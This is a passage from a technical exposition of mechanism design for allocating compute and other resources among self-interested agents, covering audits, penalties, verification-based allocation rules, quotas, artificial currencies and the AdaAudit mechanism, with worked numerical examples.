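Whether an agent does best by reporting truthfully depends on what the operator can enforce. If agents can ignore their assigned amounts, A can gain by claiming that data are worthless to it. The operator then tells B to collect all 8 samples itself. A collects 5 anyway and swaps them for 5 of B's, for a payoff of 95 instead of the 94 it would get by telling the truth. The operator can prevent this by giving no data to an agent that submits less than its assigned amount, and no credit for anything above that amount. A's assigned amount after the lie is zero, so it would get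 nothing from B and have to collect all 10 samples itself, for a payoff of 90.

Hakim and colleagues prove that truthful reporting is a Nash equilibrium with this kind of enforcement, meaning that no agent gains by lying if the others are honest. They prove the same for full enforcement, where the operator can force every agent to submit exactly its assigned amount. They don't claim that honesty is a dominant strategy in either case. With full enforcement, though, their proof implies that it is, because it establishes ex post incentive compatibility, which d'Aspremont and Gérard-Varet prove is equivalent to strategy-proofness when values are private. This argument doesn't work with the weaker enforcement, because an agent that has lied may not submit its assigned amount, and A's payoff then depends on more than the reports.

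Both versions assume that the samples are real. If A could invent 4 convincing samples, it could swap them for 4 real ones without collecting anything. Hospitals or companies that exchange records would therefore have to check what they receive. Hakim and colleagues leave open whether truthful reporting is still possible when such checks catch only some of the fabricated or filtered data.

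## Audits and penalties in a single trade

An *audit* compares an agent's report with evidence, usually at a cost, and a *penalty* is what the agent loses if the audit finds the report false. Even an audit that catches only some lies can keep agents honest if the penalty is large enough. Audits and penalties can therefore deter lies that would be profitable under the trading rule alone, such as inventing data samples to swap for real ones. They can also replace payments when agents have no use for credits.

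### How large the penalty must be

Suppose a lie gains an agent g credits if nobody checks it. The operator audits each report with probability p, an audit always reveals the truth, and a liar then pays a penalty F. The liar's expected gain is g − pF, so honesty is at least as good when

pF ≥ g.

If g is 3 and the operator audits one report in ten, F must be at least 30.

Real audits make mistakes. Suppose an audit catches 90 percent of lies but also flags 5 percent of honest reports. A liar expects to lose 0.90pF and an honest agent expects to lose 0.05pF. Only the difference discourages lying, so the condition becomes

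p(0.90 − 0.05)F ≥ g.

With g = 3 and p = 0.1, F must now be about 35.3. An honest agent loses about 0.18 credits in expectation.

If an audit catches a share a of lies and flags a share b of honest reports, an honest agent's expected loss under the smallest sufficient penalty is bg/(a − b). This depends on neither p nor F. An operator that audits half as often and doubles the penalty therefore saves money on audits but leaves honest agents' expected loss unchanged. A more accurate audit would reduce it, and the operator can improve accuracy by auditing every flagged report again. If the two audits make independent errors and the operator penalises only agents that fail both, it catches 81 percent of lies and penalises 0.25 percent of the honest reports it audits. The penalty rises slightly, to 37.2, but an honest agent's expected loss falls from 0.18 to 0.009.

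The value of g should be the gain from the most profitable lie. If no lie gains more than g whatever the others report, a sufficient penalty makes the mechanism strategy-proof for agents that care about their average payoff. If g is instead a gain averaged over the others' values, the penalty makes the mechanism only Bayesian incentive compatible. In the half-price auction, for example, lying gains nothing on average but can gain up to 0.5 for an agent that knows its rival's report. With perfect audits of one report in ten, a penalty of 5 would make that auction strategy-proof, provided the auditor could find out what the block was worth to the agent.

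### Limits on what an agent can lose

An agent with 20 credits cannot pay a penalty of 35.3. An agent that can abandon its account and open another risks only what it leaves behind, such as a deposit. If the operator can take at most 20 credits and audits one report in ten, the expected penalty offsets only 1.7 of the 3 credits an agent gains by lying. The mechanism is then ε-incentive compatible with ε = 1.3, the remaining gain. To remove that gain, the operator has to raise the audit probability p to about 0.18. If an agent can lose at most 3 credits, even auditing every report won't deter the lie, because the penalty F would have to be at least 3.53.

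The operator can make up the shortfall with a reward R for agents that pass an audit. Honest agents pass 95 percent of audits and liars pass 10 percent, so the condition becomes p(0.85)(F + R) ≥ g. With F = 20 and p = 0.1, a reward of 15.3 is enough. But the operator then pays each honest agent about 1.35 credits on average, after subtracting the penalties it wrongly collects.

False flags also affect who takes part. An honest agent that expects to gain only 0.1 from a trade will stay away if it expects to lose 0.18 to mistaken penalties, so the mechanism is no longer individually rational. If audits flagged 20 percent of honest reports instead of 5 percent, the expected loss would be 0.86, and many more agents would stay away. The operator could return 0.18 credits to every participant, and if all are honest, the mistaken penalties would cover the cost. But one honest agent in 200 would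 still lose 35.3 credits in a single trade, and an agent that could not continue its work after such a loss may stay out anyway.

### Which reports to audit

An operator wastes money by auditing reports that nobody would gain from faking. The economics of deterrence goes back to Gary Becker's 1968 work. Persico and Sahuguet (2012) credit a later auditing paper with studying deterrence that depends on what the audited party reports.

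The theory of such audits began with Robert Townsend's 1979 model of *costly state verification*, in which one party has private information and the other can pay to check it. A typical example is a lender that cannot see what a borrower earned. The lender does not need to check a borrower that repays in full, so it pays for a check only when the borrower claims it cannot.

*Samurai Accountant* (Border and Sobel, 1987) studies a principal that wants to collect money from an agent whose wealth it doesn't know. Suppose the agent has either 4 or 10 credits, and the principal wants to collect 4 from a poor agent and 7 from a rich one. A rich agent that claims to be poor pays 4 if it isn't audited and loses all 10 if it is. If the principal audits half of the claims of poverty, lying costs a rich agent 7 on average, the same as telling the truth. The principal doesn't need to audit claims of wealth,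 because no poor agent would make one.

In the general model, Border and Sobel find that under efficient schemes the principal audits at random, audits less often when the reported wealth is higher, and gives agents some money back after an audit. Dilip Mookherjee and Ivan Png extended the theory in 1989 to agents that dislike risk. Kattwinkel and Preusser (2025), in *Tight Samurai Accountant*, return to Border and Sobel's setting and show that the principal can consider only a smaller class of schemes without doing worse.

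When agents compete for resources, profitable lies usually overstate the value of an agent's job, so the operator should concentrate audits on high reports.

### Withholding the resource

The early models had one agent and allowed payments. *Optimal Allocation with Costly Verification* (Ben-Porath, Dekel and Lipman, 2014) considers several agents that want the same object, with no payments. An agent's type is the value to the operator of giving it the object, such as how much the agent's job would contribute to the operator's research. The operator can learn this value exactly, at a cost, and its only penalty is to withhold the object.

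Suppose the object is a block of compute, agents A and B each have a value equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, and a check costs 0.08. If the operator believes the higher report without checking, both agents claim 1 and it might as well choose at random, for an average value of 0.5. It can do better in four steps:

1. It checks the agent with the higher report and gives it the block only if the report is true. An agent can no longer win by exaggerating. The better of the two agents is worth 0.667 on average, so after the cost of the check the operator gets 0.587.
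2. It skips the check and keeps the block when both reports are below 0.08, because checking would cost more than the block could produce.
3. It gives the block to A without a check whenever B reports less than 0.08. A's own report then makes no difference, so A has no reason to lie. The average rises to 0.593.
4. It raises the threshold for B from 0.08 to 0.4, which brings the average to 0.608.

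When B reports 0.4, the operator does equally well on average by giving the block to A unchecked or by checking the higher report. Giving the block to A unchecked produces an average of 0.5. Checking the higher report produces the larger of A's value and 0.4, which averages 0.58, and subtracting 0.08 for the check leaves 0.5.

Ben-Porath and colleagues call this a *favoured-agent mechanism*. With more agents, the favoured agent gets the object unchecked unless another agent's net value (its reported value minus the cost of checking it) exceeds a threshold. In that case the operator checks the agent with the highest net value, which may be the favoured agent, and gives it the object if its report is true. They prove that every optimal mechanism is essentially a favoured-agent mechanism or a random choice among several equally good ones.

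Each agent does best by reporting truthfully here, whatever the others report. If B's value is 0.2, it gets nothing whether it tells the truth or claims 0.9, because the operator would check the claim before handing over the block. The favoured agent's report matters only when another agent has passed the threshold, and a false report cannot win then either. Audits therefore achieve strategy-proofness without payments, which is usually impossible when the operator cannot check reports. The operator loses nothing by requiring strategy-proofness rather than the weaker Bayesian incentive compatibility. *A Note on Optimal Allocation with Costly Verification* (Erlanson and Kleiner, 2019) establishes a general equivalence between Bayesian and ex post incentive compatible mechanisms in this setting.

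The rule gives agents a reason to be hard to check. When two agents are otherwise alike, the operator does best by favouring the one that costs more to audit, because it audits the favoured agent less often. In the example, A gets the block 58 percent of the time and B 42 percent. If B kept slightly worse records than A, and so cost slightly more to audit, B would become the favoured agent and the shares would swap. Ben-Porath and colleagues point out that this incentive could be costly for the operator.

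The rule also relies on perfect audits. An agent with a low value gets nothing if it is honest, so it loses nothing by lying. If audits miss 10 percent of lies, it can claim 1 and get the block a tenth of the time. If it had to forfeit a deposit the other 90 percent of the time, a deposit worth one ninth as much to it as the block would remove the gain.

### Penalties after the resource is gone

An operator can often check a claim only after the agent has used the resource. Dai, Blanchard and Jaillet (2025), in *Non-Monetary Mechanism Design without Priors*, explain that this limits the punishment, because the agent has already had some of the benefit that the operator could have withheld entirely before the allocation.

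*Optimal Allocation with Ex-post Verification and Limited Penalties* (Mylovanov and Zapechelnyuk, 2017) analyses the case in which the operator chooses one of several similar agents, learns the winner's true value afterwards at no cost, and can destroy a fixed fraction of the winner's gain. For example, a college can withdraw the rest of a scholarship, but not the part the student has already spent.

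Suppose the operator can punish a winner that lied by destroying three quarters of its gain. If the operator gives the block to the agent with the highest report, an agent with a very low value has almost no chance of winning honestly. By claiming the maximum, that agent gets a real chance of keeping a quarter of the block's value. Once low-value agents exaggerate, agents with middling values have to exaggerate too, and then so do those with high values. Everyone claims the maximum, so the operator chooses at random, even though it punishes every liar it selects.

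To keep agents with low values from lying, the operator has to give them a reasonable chance of winning. A liar keeps a quarter of what it wins, so the agent least likely to win must have at least a quarter of the chance of the agent most likely to win. This limits how strongly the operator can favour good jobs.

With two agents and values uniform from 0 to 1, the best rule is Mylovanov and Zapechelnyuk's *restricted-bid auction*. The operator accepts only reports between 0.44 and 0.78, and the higher report wins, with ties broken at random. An agent with a value below 0.44 reports 0.44 and one above 0.78 reports 0.78, and the operator penalises neither. An agent that reports 0.44 because its value is lower wins 22 percent of the time. If it reported 0.78, it would win 89 percent of the time but keep only a quarter of the gain, which is worth the same to it as winning 22 percent of the time.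 The winner's value averages 0.65, compared with 0.5 for a random choice.

With three or more agents, the operator only needs to ask each agent whether its value is above 0.67. It shortlists every agent that says yes, adds each of the others with a small probability, and picks a winner at random from the list. If the list is empty, it picks at random from all the agents. With three agents, the probability of adding an agent that said no is about 7 percent. An agent that says yes then wins two thirds of the time and one that says no wins one sixth of the time, a ratio of exactly four to one.

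The average value under this rule is 0.67, and more applicants cannot raise it. The best of ten agents would have an average value of 0.91, but if the operator tried harder to find that agent, low-value agents' chances of being chosen would fall so far that they would start to lie. An operator whose penalties come late therefore gains more from larger penalties than from more applicants.

### A fixed number of audits

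An operator may have a fixed audit capacity, such as one inspector for the night, rather than pay for each audit. Erlanson and Kleiner (2024), in *Optimal allocations with capacity constrained verification*, consider an operator that has more identical objects to give away than audits it can carry out. The operator audits before it allocates, the audits are perfect, and there are no payments.

They work through an example with three agents, two objects and one audit, where values are again uniform from 0 to 1. If the operator could see the values, it would give the objects to the two agents with the highest values, for an average total of 1.25. Choosing two agents at random produces an average total of 1. The operator cannot rely on the two highest reports, because it can audit only one of them. An agent with a value near 0 would have almost no chance of getting an object if it were honest,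 but might get one by reporting a high value and escaping the audit.

A simple remedy is to audit the highest report, give that agent an object if it was honest, and draw lots between the other two for the second object. This produces an average of 1.125. A liar gains nothing, because a false report changes the outcome only if it is the highest, and the operator then audits it. Every agent strictly prefers honesty, so the operator could make more use of the reports.

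Erlanson and Kleiner show that the best rule uses this room by combining selection on merit with a guaranteed chance for everyone. In the example, the rule works as follows:

- An agent that reports more than about 0.45 gets an object if its report is among the highest two.
- An agent that reports between about 0.35 and 0.45 gets one if its report is the highest.
- The operator audits one of these winners, chosen at random with suitable odds, and gives nothing to an agent that lied.
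- It allocates any remaining objects by lottery.

The lottery gives an agent with a low value about a 35 percent chance of an object. If the agent claimed a value of 1, it would be sure to win on merit but would escape the audit only about 35 percent of the time, so it gains nothing by lying. The average total is 1.223, so a single audit recovers almost nine tenths of the difference between choosing at random and knowing every value.

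This rule is Bayesian incentive compatible but not ex post incentive compatible. Suppose an agent with a value of 0.1 learns that both of the others will report more than 0.45. If it reports honestly, the other two will take both objects, no lottery will take place, and it will get nothing. It might do better by reporting a high value and escaping the audit. The operator must therefore keep reports secret until all of them are in. The favoured-agent mechanism doesn't need this precaution, because the operator checks every winner whose report made a difference.

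The same approach can work for divisible resources. *Optimal Allowance with Limited Auditing Capacity* (Brzustowski and Erlanson, 2024) studies agents that each want as much as possible and an operator that has an ideal amount for each agent but can audit only some of them. The best mechanism combines random audits of selected reports with allocations that differ from the ideal amounts.

### Planning for the worst equilibrium

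A mechanism may have several equilibria, and the revelation principle guarantees only that honesty is one of them. *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents* (Das, Yu and Zhang, 2026) assumes that agents will settle on whichever equilibrium is worst for the operator. One of its examples is a welfare programme that pays only applicants with less than $2,000 in countable assets and can audit only a fraction of them.

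In Das and colleagues' model, a large population of agents report their types, and the operator pays more for a higher report. The operator announces in advance the probability that it will audit each report. An audit reveals whether the report is false, and the penalty for a false report depends on the type the agent claimed. The expected payoff from a false report is therefore the payment minus the audit probability times the penalty, regardless of the agent's true type. All liars choose the false report with the highest expected payoff. An agent lies if that payoff is higher than its honest payment and tells the truth if it is lower. Because honest payments rise with type, every type below some threshold lies and every type above it is honest, which the paper calls a threshold structure.

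Suppose low, middle and high reports earn payments of 1, 2 and 3, and the penalty is always 4. To keep every agent honest, the operator must audit slightly more than a quarter of the middle reports and slightly more than half of the high ones. If it audits only slightly more than a quarter of the high reports and a few of the middle ones, the low agents lie but the others stay honest. When there are few low agents, the savings on audits may outweigh the loss of honesty.

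Das and colleagues show that an exact optimum may not exist when there are two types of agent. In their example, an agent receives 1 for a low report and 2 for a high one, and loses 4 if an audit catches a false high report. Half of the agents are of each type, and each audit costs the operator 1. If the operator audits a quarter of the high reports, a low agent that lies expects 2 − 4/4 = 1, the same as if it had told the truth. In the worst equilibrium, all the low agents lie and the operator's payoff is 0.25 per agent. If the operator audits slightly more than a quarter, all the low agents strictly prefer honesty and its payoff jumps to almost 1.875. Lowering the audit rate towards a quarter saves money and brings the payoff closer to 1.875, but the payoff never gets there, because at exactly a quarter the low agents may all lie again.

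In practice, the operator can audit 26 percent of high reports and get 1.87, giving up only 0.005 to protect against the worst equilibrium. Das and colleagues give an algorithm that gets within any chosen distance of the optimum, in a number of steps proportional to the square of the number of types. They also show that a larger penalty never hurts the operator, because the operator can reduce the audit probability in proportion without changing the agents' incentives. In their model, audits never flag an honest agent, so a larger penalty puts no honest agent at risk.

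Planning for the worst case matters more when the operator has a fixed budget. In the same example with 100 agents, an operator that expects honesty would plan for 50 high reports and might budget for 13 audits, just over a quarter of them. But if all 100 agents claim the high type, 13 audits cover only 13 percent of the reports. Lying then yields a low agent about 1.48, compared with 1 for honesty, so low agents still gain by lying. The results in Das and colleagues imply that the operator needs a budget of more than 25 audits to prevent this, although it will use only about half of them if everyone is honest. It also has to announce that it will concentrate its audits on high reports if it receives more of them than expected, so it needs to know how many high types there are.

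### Repairing approximate VCG

The Vickrey–Clarke–Groves rule stops being strategy-proof when the operator can't find the best allocation. In *Truthful and Trustworthy IoT AI Agents via Immediate-Penalty Enforcement*, Shao, Shimizu and colleagues (2025) try to fix this with audits in a market where households buy and sell electricity through software agents. The operator chooses an allocation with a quick method that always achieves at least a share α of the best total value. The operator then compares each agent's bid with its true value and, in the same round, penalizes any detected difference larger than a set tolerance.

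They argue that no lie can gain more than (1 − α)C, where C is the most that any one agent can add to the total value. If the operator detects a lie with probability ρ, the penalty must therefore exceed

(1 − α)C/ρ.

This is the condition pF ≥ g with ρ in place of p and (1 − α)C in place of g. If α is 0.9, C is 10 and ρ is 0.8, the penalty must exceed 1.25.

Shao and colleagues tested the rule on 12 simulated agents that learned to bid by trial and error. With a fixed penalty, more than 90 percent of bids were truthful, within the tolerance, when α was at least 0.8, but the agents consistently learned to misreport when α was 0.6 or less. The change came at around 0.7, where results varied widely between runs. In a borderline case, half the standard penalty did not stop misreporting, while double the standard penalty reliably did. The smallest penalty that worked fell almost linearly as α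 rose, as the formula predicts.

The experiments suggest that learning agents respond to the size of the penalty, but the formula for setting it is doubtful. It relies on the claim that no lie can gain more than (1 − α)C. Shao and colleagues give a one-sentence proof of this claim, but it doesn't hold in general. Suppose six buyers and six sellers form six pairs, and each pair gains 10 by trading. The best total is 60, no agent contributes more than 10, and α is 0.9, so the claimed limit on the gain from lying is 1. But under VCG payments, an agent's payoff equals the total value minus a fixed amount. If the operator's method finds an allocation worth 54, and one agent's lie leads it to the allocation worth 60, that agent gains 6. A safe penalty would have to be based on the total value in the market, which may be much larger than any one agent's contribution.

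The threshold also doesn't account for false flags, although the simulated monitor sees bids with some noise and can therefore penalise honest agents. Most importantly, the method assumes that the monitor knows each agent's true value. An operator that knew this could allocate the electricity without asking agents to report it. The method makes more sense when the operator learns the true values only after the trade, for instance from a meter.

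### Whether the operator will carry out the audits

All these rules assume that the operator does what it announced. But if the threat of audits keeps agents honest, the operator has less reason to carry them out, because each audit costs money and finds nothing. In the favoured-agent mechanism, an operator that trusts B's report of 0.9 can save 0.08 by giving B the block without a check. If agents expect this, B has nothing to lose by claiming 0.9 when its value is 0.2.

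The two-type example from Das and colleagues shows how much the operator can lose if it decides whether to audit only after seeing the reports. An audit costs 1 and brings in 4 if the report is false, so it is worthwhile only if at least a quarter of the high reports are false. If fewer were false, the operator would stop auditing and more agents would lie. If more were false, it would audit every high report and lying would stop. In equilibrium, therefore, exactly a quarter of the high reports are false, which means that a third of the low agents lie. The operator still audits a quarter of the high reports. It carries out more audits than it would with a binding promise, yet more agents lie, and its payoff is 1.33 instead of almost 1.875.

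The outcome is worse if the operator gains nothing from catching liars. In Mylovanov and Zapechelnyuk's model, the penalty only destroys part of the winner's benefit, so the operator gains from threatening it but never from imposing it. An operator that could change its mind would never impose the penalty, so every agent would claim the maximum. The model therefore assumes full commitment.

To make a promise to audit credible, the operator has to give up the option of skipping the audits. It could pay for them in advance, so that cancelling them saves nothing, or hire an outside auditor whose contract specifies how many reports to check. It could let a program select reports using random numbers that the agents can verify afterwards. It could also publish the number of audits, since agents can't otherwise tell an operator that audits 10 percent of reports from one that audits none. *Efficient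 Committed Budget for Implementing Target Audit Probability for Many Inspectees* (Yim, 2009) addresses the budget an auditor has to set aside to carry out a given audit probability. The example with 100 agents shows that a budget covering only the audits needed when everyone is honest may be too small to deter misreporting.

Agents also need protection against too much enforcement. If the operator keeps the penalties and audits sometimes flag honest reports, it can profit by auditing more than it announced or by ignoring evidence in an agent's favour. With a penalty of 35.3 credits and a false-flag rate of 5 percent, each audit of an honest agent brings in about 1.8 credits on average, so any audit that costs less than this is profitable even if nobody lies. Sending the penalties to a third party removes this incentive, but it also removes the operator's financial reason to audit, so the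 operator depends even more on a prepaid budget or an outside auditor. The auditor should be paid for each audit it completes, not for each liar it finds.

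## Repeated trade with quotas, budgets and exclusion

An operator that allocates a resource only once has to penalize exaggeration by taking credits, a deposit or some of the resource itself. If the same agents return every night, the operator can instead reduce an exaggerating agent's claim on the next night's compute, which matters to the agent even if it has no use for credits. *A self-contained karma economy for the dynamic allocation of common resources* (2022) states that promising or denying future service can encourage honesty in much the same way as money.

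### Quotas

Suppose A and B want the same block of compute every night for 100 nights. Each agent's need is urgent half the time, independently of the other agent's need and of earlier nights. The block is worth 3 to an agent with an urgent need and 1 to an agent with a routine one. The operator wants to give it to whichever agent has the urgent need, and to toss a coin when their needs are equal. On a single night without payments, both agents would claim urgency, so the operator would toss a coin and the block's value to the winner would average 2. With honest reports it would average 2.5.

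Jackson and Sonnenschein (2007), in *Overcoming Incentive Constraints by Linking Decisions*, propose rationing the reports. Each agent must claim urgency on exactly 50 of the 100 nights. If B claims urgency half the time, a claim raises A's chance of winning from one quarter to three quarters. On a routine night, this increase is worth 0.5 to A. But a false claim leaves A with one fewer claim for its urgent nights, when a claim is worth 1.5, so A loses 1 unit overall.

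The general proof uses the same idea. The quota fixes how often A sends each report, so A can only choose which report to send on which night. If A swaps its reports between two nights, the other agents' prospects stay the same. So if the swap helped A, the operator could have built it into the allocation rule, making A better off and nobody worse off. The operator starts with a rule that allows no such improvement, so the swap cannot help.

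A will usually have slightly more or fewer than 50 urgent nights, so the quota forces it to misreport on about 4 nights in 100 on average. An agent with spare claims also gains from using them on routine nights. Over 100 nights, A has 2 spare claims on average and gains 0.5 from each, which works out to 0.01 per night. Over 10,000 nights it has about 20, so the gain falls to 0.001 per night. The typical gap between the number of urgent nights and the quota grows roughly with the square root of the number of rounds T, so the share of false reports and the gain per round both shrink roughly as 1/√T. *Comment on Jackson and Sonnenschein (2007)* (Ball, Jackson and Kattwinkel, 2022) corrected a bound in the original definition of approximate truthfulness, but the share of lies still approaches zero as rounds are added.

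Quotas also protect an honest agent from its rivals. B has to claim urgency 50 times too, and it cannot tell which nights are urgent for A. Whatever B does, its claims coincide with about half of A's urgent nights, so an honest A gets nearly the payoff it would get if B were honest too. Jackson and Sonnenschein use this to show that every equilibrium, not just the honest one, gives the agents close to their intended payoffs when there are many rounds.

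With a third agent, C, this protection needs an extra rule. If B claims urgency only on odd nights and C only on even ones, A always faces a rival claim and wins half of its urgent nights instead of 58 percent. The operator therefore checks whether the combined reports of B and C look like independent draws, and replaces them with random ones if they don't.

Rationing also works for trade between owners. In another of Jackson and Sonnenschein's examples, a seller's value is equally likely to be 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 or 0.9, and a buyer's is equally likely to be 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 or 1. For a single trade, no mechanism is efficient, voluntary and incentive compatible. But if they must report each value in a fifth of their trades, the share of trades decided correctly approaches 100 percent as the number of trades grows. The quota could still make a seller sell at a loss if its value happened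 to be at least 0.7 in every trade. Jackson and Sonnenschein therefore let each agent reject the whole set of trades after seeing the results. They don't let it reject individual trades, because it could then misreport selectively and withdraw from the trades that went badly.

These results first assume that agents report on all the rounds at once. When needs arise one night at a time, an agent that has used up its claims of urgency has to report every later need as routine. The method still comes close to the intended payoffs if there are enough rounds and the agents are patient enough.

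### Budgets of artificial currency

A quota for every possible report becomes clumsy when values can be any number from 0 to 1. The operator can instead give each agent a budget of artificial credits that have no use outside the mechanism. *Dynamic Allocation of Public Goods with Approximate Core Equilibria* (2025) gives a general template. In each round, the operator runs an ordinary mechanism with payments and deducts the payments from the agents' budgets. Once an agent's balance falls below the most it could owe in a round, the operator treats all its later reports as 0.

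Suppose A and B have independent values uniform from 0 to 1, and the operator runs a second-price auction on each of 600 nights. An honest agent pays 1/6 of a credit per night on average, so the operator gives each agent 100 credits. If B is honest, A does about as well as it can by reporting honestly too, because its budget then lasts until roughly the last night. A would run out early if it reported more than its values, and would end up with credits it can't use if it reported less.

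The budget has to be right for this to work. If the operator gave A 200 credits by mistake and B stayed honest, A would do best to report about twice its true value every night. It would then win three quarters of the auctions instead of half. Even with the right budget of 100 credits, A's spending over 600 nights typically differs from the budget by about 6 credits, so towards the end A has some reason to report more or less than its true value.

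The mechanism is therefore only approximately Bayesian incentive compatible. *From Monetary to Nonmonetary Mechanism Design via Artificial Currencies* (Gorokh, Banerjee and Iyer, 2021) analysed this approach. According to *Near-Optimal Mechanisms for Resource Allocation Without Monetary Transfers* (Blanchard and Jaillet, 2024), the 2021 paper showed that when values come from a finite list, an agent gains at most order √(log T/T) per round by misreporting. If the constant factor is 1, that is about 0.01 per round when T is 100,000. The total value lost over all T rounds stays below a constant.

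*Robust Pseudo-Markets for Reusable Public Resources* (2023) attributes much of the recent interest in artificial currency to its practical success in allocating university courses, donations to food banks and capacity on cloud platforms. *To Spend or to Gain* (2024) points out that most of the recent theory assumes a fixed number of rounds and a starting budget that agents cannot replenish. A market for AI agents may have no natural end date for settling such budgets.

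### Promised future utility

An operator can make honesty exactly optimal by keeping a more detailed account. It records the total payoff it has promised each agent from future rounds and adjusts these promises after every report.

In the first example, claiming urgency is worth 1.5 to A on an urgent night and 0.5 on a routine one. Suppose each claim lowers the payoff promised to A by 1. A then gains 0.5 from an honest claim and loses 0.5 from a false one, so it does best to tell the truth every night. The operator can deliver the reduction by giving B the block on two later nights when both needs are routine, instead of tossing a coin. A loses 1 unit on average, B gains the same amount, and the total value doesn't change. A claim of urgency is worth more to A while ties go to B, so the operator has to recalculate the reduction as A's promised payoff changes.

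Balseiro, Gurkan and Sun (2019) developed this approach for allocation among several agents in *Multiagent Mechanism Design without Money*, and Blanchard and Jaillet extended it to general distributions of values. The mechanism is exactly Bayesian incentive compatible, but the operator sometimes has to give the resource to the wrong agent to keep a promise. Blanchard and Jaillet show that the average loss per round never needs to exceed an amount of order 1/√T. How much smaller it can be depends on how often the operator can favour either agent cheaply:

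- If values come from a short list and ties between agents are rare, the loss usually stays at order 1/√T, because every favour costs a fixed amount.
- If values are spread smoothly over the same range, it falls to about 1/T. The operator can wait for rounds in which the agents' values are nearly equal.
- If exact ties are common and trade has no fixed end, it can become exponentially small as agents become more patient. With a known last round it cannot fall faster than 1/T.

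Artificial currency mechanisms lose less value in some of these cases because they allow small gains from lying. Blanchard and Jaillet describe this as a trade-off in which an operator can accept either slightly imperfect incentives or slightly imperfect allocations.

All three methods require the operator to know the distribution of each agent's needs. If A's need is urgent on 70 nights in 100 and its quota is 50, it has to report 20 urgent nights as routine. If its need is urgent on only 30 nights, it can report 20 routine nights as urgent. The expected payments that determine a budget and the calculations behind the promises also depend on these distributions.

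If an operator learns the distributions from past reports, exaggerated reports can distort its estimates. The record contains exaggerations if agents had a reason to exaggerate under the earlier rule, and an agent that expects the operator to set its quota from the record has a reason to inflate it. Dai and colleagues explain that Yin, Agrawal and Zeevi (2022) avoid this problem when all agents share one distribution, because the operator can compare each agent's reports with everyone else's. This comparison doesn't help if agents with different goals have different needs.

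### Excluding agents that lie

Dai and colleagues study an operator that doesn't know the agents' value distributions and uses audits instead. In their model, K agents compete for one resource in each of T rounds. Each agent's value for the resource lies between 0 and 1 and is drawn afresh each round from the agent's own distribution. The agents know one another's distributions. The operator can audit only the winner, and only after the winner has received the resource. An audit reveals the winner's true value for that round. The operator cannot take the resource back or collect a payment, so it can penalize an agent only by ignoring it in later rounds.

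Their baseline mechanism gives the resource to the agent with the highest report, audits the winner with a fixed probability p, and permanently excludes any agent whose report was false. A lie gains an agent at most 1, since no round is worth more than that. The lie puts the agent's whole expected future payoff at risk with probability p. Honesty is therefore sure to be best when

p × expected future payoff ≥ 1.

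This is the condition for a single trade, with the agent's future access as the penalty.

Suppose three agents have values drawn uniformly from 0.5 to 1. If all are honest, each expects to gain about 0.29 per round. With p at 1 percent, the condition holds while at least 343 rounds remain. In a sequence of 100,000 rounds, agents might exaggerate only near the end.

Dai and colleagues also bound the total value lost, and their argument needs no assumption about when agents lie. An agent that always tells the truth is never excluded. It gets the resource whenever its value is the highest, except when a rival wins by exaggerating. Each rival can do this about 1/p times on average before an audit catches it, so honesty costs the agent at most (K − 1)/p compared with a world in which everybody is honest. In equilibrium, no agent does worse than it would by being honest. The K agents together therefore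 lose at most

K(K − 1)/p,

and the operator carries out pT audits on average. With K = 3, p = 0.01 and T = 100,000, the loss is at most 600 units and the operator carries out 1,000 audits. In the example with values from 0.5 to 1, the best possible total is 87,500, so the loss is less than 0.7 percent. The bound holds in every equilibrium in which each agent's strategy remains a best response after any history.

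The operator can reduce the loss only by auditing more. If each audit costs 0.1, the sum of the bound on the loss and the total audit cost is smallest when p is about 2.4 percent, at about 490. This minimum grows in proportion to √T.

### Auditing more as the end approaches

A fixed audit rate is wasteful because agents have much more to lose at the start than at the end. With 100,000 rounds left, an agent in the example expects to gain about 29,000 units, so auditing one win in 29,000 would deter it from lying. With 343 rounds left, the operator needs to audit one win in a hundred, and with three left it cannot be sure of deterring a lie even if it audits every win. If the operator knew each agent's expected payoff per round and set the audit rate to match, it would need only about 40 audits in 100,000 rounds.

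*AdaAudit*, Dai and colleagues' main mechanism, estimates what the operator doesn't know. After round t, T − t rounds remain. If an agent's estimated share of wins is q, the mechanism audits its win with probability

4(1 + K²) / ((T − t)·q·c),

or with certainty if this is above 1. The constant c is a minimum value. Dai and colleagues assume that at least one agent always values the resource at c or more and that the operator knows c, although it need not know which agent this is. A reserve price, below which the operator keeps the resource, can play the same role.

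Under efficient allocation, every win is then worth at least c, so q·c is a cautious estimate of the agent's payoff per round. The factor 1 + K² covers the immediate gain from a lie and the possible difference between the agent's actual future payoff and its payoff under full honesty. The factor 4 allows for an estimate of q that is up to four times the true value. The audit probability rises near the end because an excluded agent has fewer rounds left to lose.

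The operator estimates q by counting wins, which are harder to manipulate than reported values, but agents can still distort the count. Suppose an ordinary statistical method gives a badly wrong estimate with probability 1/T. An agent could behave honestly for the first half of the counting period, check whether chance had already made the estimate inaccurate, and manipulate the count only if it had. Dai and colleagues show that the standard guarantee then allows the probability of a bad estimate to rise from 1/T to as much as 1/√T.

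In AdaAudit, the operator therefore asks every agent whether a new estimate is wrong. If the estimate for agent A is too high, the operator will audit A too seldom. A can then exaggerate and take wins from its rivals, so they have a reason to object. If the estimate is too low, the operator will audit A too often, and A can object. When any agent objects, the operator discards the estimate and audits all of A's wins until it has a new one. After excluding an agent, the operator also restarts the estimates for all the remaining agents, because they will now win more often.

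A seems to have less reason to object than its rivals do. In a model with perfect audits, an honest agent loses nothing when the operator checks it, so A may not care whether the estimate is too low. If A stays silent, the main drawback is that the operator runs unnecessary audits. An agent that had to spend time preparing evidence for each audit would have more reason to object.

Dai and colleagues prove that AdaAudit has an equilibrium in which the total loss is at most K² for any number of rounds, and the expected number of audits is of order K³ log T/c. For three agents, the loss is at most 9 units. The table compares the mechanisms over 100,000 rounds when c is 0.5 and each agent wins a third of the time. The AdaAudit figure comes from its formula, assuming the estimates are exactly right, and excludes the extra audits needed to make them.

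| Mechanism | Most value lost | Expected audits |
|---|---|---|
| Audit 1 percent of wins | 600 | 1,000 |
| Audit two thirds of wins | 9 | 66,667 |
| AdaAudit | 9 | about 1,700 |

AdaAudit needs more audits than the 1 percent rule here, because its safety factors make it audit every win in the last 240 rounds. But it limits the loss far more tightly, and its number of audits grows slowly. Over 10 million rounds it would carry out about 2,800 audits, compared with 100,000 under the 1 percent rule.

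### What the theorem guarantees

AdaAudit's guarantee is weaker than the baseline's in one way. The baseline limits the loss in every equilibrium, but Dai and colleagues prove a limit for only one equilibrium of AdaAudit. There may be others in which agents lie more or object to accurate estimates.

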